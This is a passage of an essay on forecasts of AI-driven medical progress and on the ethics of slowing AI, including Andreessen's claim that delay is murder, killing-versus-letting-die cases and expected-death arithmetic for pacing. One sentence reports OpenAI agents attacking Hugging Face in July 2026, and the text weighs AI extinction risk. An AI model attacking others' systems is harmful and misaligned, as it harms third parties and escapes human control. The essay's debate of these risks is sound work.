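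The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports a later survey that covered health directly, with answers given between 16 June and 7 July 2026. The panel forecast US life expectancy and deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, assuming either slow or rapid AI progress by 2030.

| Median expert forecast | Latest figure | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
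|---|---|---|---|
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years |
| Yearly deaths from the three diseases in 2050 | 2.5 million | 1.65 million | 0.5 million |

A forecast of half a million deaths in 2050 is much less optimistic than Amodei's forecast of reliable prevention and treatment for nearly all infectious disease within a decade. Many panel members doubted that new treatments would be a major factor, because poverty and weak health systems cause so many of these deaths. Amodei says that whether infectious diseases disappear everywhere depends on poverty and inequality, but he also argues that people generally get and use new drugs once they exist. The slow spread of Covid-19 vaccines and cancer drugs is evidence against the claim about drugs.

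Amodei's central idea is that AI would bring the rest of the century's medical progress early. The slow-AI forecast of life expectancy, 85 years, is a rough guide to what that progress would achieve without powerful AI. If AI delivered all of it in ten years and nothing more, Americans would live to 85 on average, not 150. Most experts on the panel therefore seem to expect less than Amodei does from a century of biology, however fast it happens.

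Halving death rates once would add slightly less than the ten-year gap between slow and rapid AI. This offers some support for the size of the effect Jones assumes, but not for its timing, since he assumes mortality halves immediately. If mortality fell gradually from 1% to 0.5% over 70 years, the cutoff near the utility ceiling would drop from 25% to about 16%. A median forecast also barely reflects the chance of a catastrophe, which a decision about AI has to include.

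### Other forecasts and surveys

Nearer-term forecasts of life expectancy predict much smaller gains. WTW (2025), a consultancy that advises pension schemes, estimated how much AI might add to life expectancy in the UK over ten years. Halving deaths linked to surgery would add less than a month, better care for diabetes six months, and healthier lifestyles a year. WTW considers a total of about two years feasible but doesn't estimate how likely it is.

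The Global Burden of Disease study forecasts that world life expectancy will rise by 4.9 years for men and 4.2 for women between 2022 and 2050, according to Medical Xpress (2024). The study attributes the gain mostly to public health measures. If powerful AI arrived soon and did what Amodei expects, this forecast would be far too low.

Death rates can also rise, and not all forecasters take further gains for granted. In 2024, 116 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 25% chance that US life expectancy at birth for both sexes would fall below 75 before 2040, though the question wasn't about AI.

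Surveys of the drug industry are harder to interpret. Quartz's *Optimism for AI-powered drug discovery is rising* describes a survey in which 15% of biopharmaceutical workers said AI was already doing transformative work in research and development. Three-quarters expected it to transform drug discovery by 2030, which could mean anything from quicker chemistry to many more cures. A proprietary survey in Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* (2026) suggests that new drug programmes could grow by more than 10% in three to five years. This is far below a tenfold rise in major discoveries, although the companies are probably not planning for AI as strong as the kind Amodei describes.

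### How far to trust the forecasters

Amodei and Hassabis run companies that benefit when people believe AI will cure disease. Amodei has written that he long avoided the subject partly because AI companies can sound like propagandists when they praise their own products. He also has experience in biology, where he worked on measuring proteins and on probes for studying brain cells. Javorsky's employer, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns against superintelligence, so she has an institutional interest in the opposite conclusion.

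The panel's experts have less to gain from either answer. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) says they receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys and can win prizes for accuracy. In the first three surveys, the typical expert spent 44 minutes on five or six questions. The experts in the 2025 drug survey were computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. Doctors and biologists were not a separate group, which is a serious weakness for questions about medicine.

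Much of the disagreement with Amodei is about when powerful AI will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expects artificial general intelligence in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. On that timeline, even if Amodei were right about biology, the medical gains he predicts would come in the late 2050s instead of the 2030s, too late for many people who are old today.

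The panel may be too cautious about this. In 2025, only 23% of its experts expected AI to solve at least 90% of the problems in the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2030. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the even harder fourth tier, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

That mistake is a good reason to expect powerful AI sooner than the panel does, but a weaker reason to expect cures sooner, because mathematics is one of the fields where, as Pierson notes, AI can practise freely and check its answers. The panel's medical forecasts can first be checked against results for 2027, the year in which it expects AI-discovered drugs to make up 1.6% of new drug sales. No AI-discovered drug has been approved yet, so the result may depend on whether zasocitinib reaches the market that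 year and whether the judges count it as an AI drug.

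## Whether slowing AI makes anyone responsible for deaths

Some supporters of faster AI argue that people who slow it are to blame for the deaths it would have prevented. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), quoted by 404 Media, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that any slowing of AI "will cost lives" and called the deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder".

### The argument behind the claim

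Andreessen states this as a belief. Written out as an argument, it has four premises:

1. At full speed, AI would save people who will otherwise die.
2. Slowing AI would stop it from saving them.
3. Stopping a rescue is morally like killing the person who needed it.
4. Nothing about AI justifies stopping this rescue.

The argument that slowing AI makes someone responsible for deaths relies on factual premises about what AI would do and what a slowdown would prevent. It also relies on the moral premises that stopping a rescue is like killing and that nothing justifies stopping this one, though the last premise also depends on how dangerous AI is.

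Early critics mostly did not challenge Andreessen's moral premises. 404 Media accused him of attacking a strawman, since most people like technology. Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone seriously wanted to slow AI in science and medicine, and what he made of the lives that AI could end. The first question has less force in 2026, because many people want to slow the same general models that AI companies now use for biology. The second remains a serious problem for his argument.

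The word "murder" also implies intent. Someone who supports a slowdown may foresee that patients will die waiting for a cure, but doesn't want them to die and would be glad if they recovered some other way. So "murder" is the wrong word, but the lack of intent doesn't remove all blame. A factory owner who knowingly poisons a town's water to save money is to blame for the resulting deaths, even without wanting anyone to die.

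### Killing, letting die and blocking a rescue

Most people think pushing a stranger into a river is worse than walking past a stranger who is already drowning, even if both strangers die. Philosophers call this the distinction between doing and allowing harm. In *Killing and Letting Die* (1984), Philippa Foot explained it in terms of rights. She argued that people have a right to be free from interference and may also have a right to help, but that interfering with someone usually requires a stronger reason than withholding help.

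Andreessen's claim would be weak if slowing AI only withheld help, but someone who blocks a rescue does more than that. The American philosopher Jeff McMahan discusses such a case in *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid* (1993). A man jumps from a burning building, and a firefighter puts a net under him and hurries off to help elsewhere. The man's enemy then pulls the net away, and the man dies. McMahan thinks the enemy killed him, even though the enemy didn't start the fire or push him, and most people would agree.

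In McMahan's variation of the case, the firefighter sees two more people jump and moves the net to catch them, so the first man dies. McMahan thinks the firefighter let him die but didn't kill him. On his account, it matters who provided the protection and whether it was already working without further effort from that person.

Decisions about AI resemble different versions of this story.

| Decision about AI | Closest version of the rescue |
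|---|---|
| A government declines to pay for medical AI | A passer-by has no net and doesn't fetch one |
| A company slows its own research | A firefighter carrying a net stops before reaching the building |
| A law bans more powerful AI | An official holds the firefighter back |

A legal ban is closer to blocking a rescue than to failing to help, which strengthens Andreessen's claim. If a ban kept a cure from a dying patient, lawmakers would have used the threat of punishment to stop the people who could have built the AI to find it. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* reports that US senator Bernie Sanders is drafting a bill to ban superintelligence, with 20-year prison sentences for anyone who works on it. He and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez also support a bill to outlaw building more AI computing power in the United States, according to Washington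 Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*.

A ban still differs from pulling away a net that would have caught a falling man, because nobody has yet built an AI that can do what Andreessen hopes. Philosophers also disagree about how to classify blocking a rescue. Matthew Hanser argues in *Killing, Letting Die and Preventing People from Being Saved* (1999) that it is distinct from both killing and letting die. On that view, a ban could be seriously wrong without being anything like murder.

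### A rescue that endangers other people

The net in McMahan's example can't hurt anyone, but AI might, so another of Foot's examples fits this problem better. A driver is racing to save five people from the rising tide, but can reach them only by running over a man trapped on the narrow road. Foot thinks the driver must not do it. Someone who blocked the road to protect the trapped man would leave five people to drown, but few would call that person a murderer.

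The trapped man faces certain death, while AI carries only a chance of disaster, but that chance applies to everyone. In *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) reports that Altman once put the risk of extinction from AI at about 2%. Amodei has repeatedly given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which covers more than extinction. Smith imagines a salesman offering a wonderful new microwave that has a 2% to 25% chance of destroying the human race. Unlike a customer who can turn the salesman away, people cannot opt out of a catastrophe that kills everyone.

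Smith thinks developers might take such a risk because they believe that someone else will build the AI if they don't, or that it will make them immortal if it doesn't kill them. The hope of immortality might justify gambling with one's own life, but it doesn't give anyone permission to gamble with other people's lives.

Consent can't be an absolute requirement, because almost everything people do puts others at some risk. Drivers don't ask each pedestrian for permission. People accept this because the danger from each trip is tiny, nearly everyone benefits from roads, and elected governments set the rules. Launching an AI with a 2% chance of killing everyone is far more dangerous than a car trip. An early launch also isn't clearly in everyone's interest, since an old person may gain from it while a child would do better to wait.

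Some medical rules do seem to block a rescue. Persuasion's *Medical Research Is Hopelessly Caught in Red Tape* describes Jake Seliger, a writer with advanced throat cancer who would have tried anything that might help but struggled to get into clinical trials. He died in 2024. Sid Sijbrandij, a billionaire who co-founded the software company GitLab, hired a team to get through similar rules after his bone cancer returned, and he has been free of it since 2025. One recovery can't show that Seliger would have lived, but the rules protected him from a danger he accepted and that threatened hardly anyone else. Andreessen's claim is much stronger against rules like these than against limits on powerful AI, whose risks could fall on the whole world and not just on the people who accept them.

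Consent is a problem for a slowdown too, because a dying patient who would take the gamble on faster AI hasn't agreed to wait. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Humanity's Flight 93 Moment* proposes that voters and their representatives take control from companies that run dangerous AI experiments. The title refers to the passengers on a plane hijacked in 2001, who voted before they attacked the hijackers.

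American voters would probably choose caution. Two-thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*. Townhall cites a September 2026 poll in which most respondents, including most Trump voters, wanted to halt superintelligence development immediately.

A vote would be more legitimate than a decision by a company's board. But Americans are only about 4% of the people at risk, and a healthy majority could vote for a delay that leads to the deaths of a sick minority. If, as Foot argues, the right not to be harmed is stronger than the right to be helped, people who haven't agreed to the danger have a better claim than people who haven't agreed to the delay. This argument is weaker as a case for a ban, because a ban also interferes with researchers and with patients who would willingly take the risk.

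### What else the argument would condemn

Any argument that makes people who slow AI responsible for the deaths that follow would also make people who speed it up responsible for the deaths they risk. Suppose launching an AI one year sooner raises the risk of extinction by one percentage point. With 8.2 billion people alive, that adds 82 million expected deaths. Since 62 million people die each year from all causes, the earlier launch would cause more expected deaths than it prevented, even if AI ended every death.

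The case for speed is weaker if causing a death is worse than blocking a rescue. If an AI would end all deaths and all deaths count equally, avoiding a year's delay is worth about 0.76 percentage points of extra risk of killing everyone. If causing a death is ten times as bad as blocking a rescue, that figure falls to less than 0.08 points. Developers could object that they wouldn't intend any deaths, but the people who want to slow them down wouldn't intend any either.

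If Andreessen's argument were right, ordinary decisions about medical research would also be wrong. Suppose a government can afford only one of two studies, each of which would save 1,000 lives. Whichever it funds, 1,000 people will die whom the other study would have saved. If every death that a different decision could have prevented is a form of murder, the government is guilty either way, and so is an investor who backs a video game instead of a cancer drug.

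Andreessen could answer that declining to fund a study only withholds help, while a ban prevents others from helping. That is reasonable, but it would limit his claim to bans and similar laws. He wrote about "any deceleration of AI", which would include a company's own decision to spend another month on safety tests.

It is also far from certain that AI would save these patients. Most new drugs fail in trials, and Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* argues that better ones would still take time to test. Uncertainty reduces the harm a person can expect to do, but it doesn't excuse them. Pulling a net from under someone who is falling is terrible even if the net had only a one-in-ten chance of holding. But the net could only have helped, while AI might either save the patients or kill them, so someone who slows it may be protecting them.

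### If only the number of deaths matters

Consequentialists judge actions only by their results, so they would reject most of these distinctions. For them, allowing a death is as bad as causing one, and a slowdown that leads to a million deaths is as bad as any other decision that leads to as many. They can also accept that not funding a good medical study may be as bad as killing, though they might see no benefit in punishing anyone for it.

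The view that only expected deaths matter supports Andreessen's claim that stopping a rescue is like killing. But it also implies that slowing AI is right whenever doing so prevents more expected deaths than it causes, which makes the claim that nothing justifies a slowdown much harder to defend. If AI would end all deaths, a consequentialist who counts only people now alive should support a one-year delay that cuts the risk of extinction by one percentage point and oppose one that cuts it by only half a point.

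People who reject consequentialism often agree that very large stakes can outweigh a right. They might normally forbid imposing a deadly risk on strangers but allow it to prevent tens of millions of deaths a year. This argument is probably the best moral case for speed, because it doesn't require calling regulators murderers. But it also permits a ban that blocks a rescue if the ban prevents a large enough catastrophe. Under this view, as under consequentialism, the answer depends on how much safer a delay would make AI.

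### The 2026 debate over pacing AI

The dispute became more urgent after OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. More than 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to "pace", or slow, AI that automates its own development.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger if developers used the time for safety research. He knows the harm a delay can do, because his father died of a disease that medicine learned to cure a few years later. He still expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he says that pacing doesn't mean halting progress. Altman agreed that AI companies need to pace their work, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace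 AI development*.

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He judges a slowdown by what developers would do with the extra time. This is also a good way to judge it morally, because a delay that makes nobody safer would only lead to more deaths.

Some opponents of a slowdown cite the risk to patients. Townhall's *If Whoever Wins AI Wins, Why Are We Preventing It From Reaching Its Full Potential in Healthcare?* (2026) warns of missed insights and delayed diagnoses. It reports that a quarter of hospital patients on Medicare, the US health programme mainly for older people, were harmed by their care in a single month, and that reviewers judged 43% of the harm preventable. It adds that US regulators had authorised 1,614 medical devices that use AI by June 2026.

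These figures show that hospitals need to improve, but not that slowing AI would hinder them. The devices are already approved, and Amodei wants to slow only the most powerful general models. 80,000 Hours points out that people could keep using ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini even if companies stopped building anything stronger. The argument that slowing AI harms patients is more convincing for future cures that only stronger models could find.

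Faster, Please!, a newsletter that favours rapid economic growth, says that AI enthusiasts use the prospect of a world without cancer to justify "nearly any and all downsides". But not every patient wants AI sped up on their behalf. Pierson, the AI professor with a high inherited risk of cancer, would rather wait.

Supporters of a slowdown also appeal to patient safety. The Progressive's *The AI Race is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026) warns that AI could help criminals attack hospitals. It cites the 2024 ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, a billing and technology company, which affected about 193 million people and disrupted care across the United States. It also describes a test in which a language model underestimated the urgency of 52% of medical emergencies. The danger of stronger hacking tools is a fair reason to slow the models that provide them, but the model's errors in the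 test are a better reason to regulate medical chatbots than to slow AI in general.

Another objection to limits on AI, which doesn't depend on harm to patients, is that they won't work. The Washington Free Beacon makes this argument, noting that four more countries acquired nuclear weapons after the treaty meant to stop their spread. If a rival country built the AI anyway, a ban in one country might cause few deaths, since the cures would still arrive, but it would also do little to prevent a catastrophe.

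### Too much caution and too little

A common argument for pacing is that too much caution would do far less harm than too little. Suppose society waits two years for an AI that was safe all along and would have ended all deaths. About 124 million people would die because of the delay. If society instead launches at once and the AI kills everyone, 8.2 billion people die, about 66 times as many. The two-year wait is therefore worthwhile if it has more than a 1-in-66 chance, or 1.5%, of preventing this catastrophe. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths and give each person saved another ten years, a chance of about 1 in 2,600 is enough.

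The comparison favours some caution, but too much caution could still do harm, since 124 million deaths would be among the worst losses in history. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, write that nobody should slow AI lightly, because the technology could lead to new cures. They want the government to prepare now for a slowdown, using measures that would do little harm if the fears prove exaggerated. Preparation alone wouldn't delay cures, so even someone who accepted Andreessen's moral premises could support it.

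Pacing might also bring cures sooner. Venkatesh Rao (2026) sums up this idea in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". For example, pacing could prevent a disaster that killed far fewer than everyone but led governments to ban advanced AI for ten years. If rushing carried a one-in-five chance of such a ban and a two-year slowdown removed that risk, the expected delay would be two years either way.

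The delays that Amodei has proposed are short. In November he set out principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and it is delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. A 90-day wait would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by about 0.2 percentage points, even if it delayed medicine by the full 90 days and AI would end all deaths. Repeated waits could add up to a longer delay, which would require a larger cut in risk to be worthwhile.

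A voluntary slowdown is easier to defend against Andreessen's argument than a compulsory one, because a company that slows its own work doesn't block anyone else's. But 80,000 Hours argues that no company wants to slow down first, since rivals would attract its customers, investors and best researchers. A lasting slowdown may therefore need a law, which looks more like blocking a rescue and needs a stronger justification.

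Amodei rejects a full pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because of AI's benefits. He also rejects comparing AI development to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because careful developers and good laws can reduce that chance. If he is right, developers who skip precautions can't blame a catastrophe on bad luck. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts this view more than he argues for it, and doubts that competent management and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable.

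In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by an international agreement. He thinks that making the risk very small will take many years, not one or two. If the wait lasted ten years and AI would otherwise have ended all deaths, more than 600 million people would die during it, and the delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 7.6 percentage points to be worthwhile for people now alive. Someone who puts the risk at 25% could believe that ten years of research would achieve this, but someone who accepts Altman's old estimate of 2% could not, because even removing the whole risk would save fewer of the people now alive than would die during the delay.
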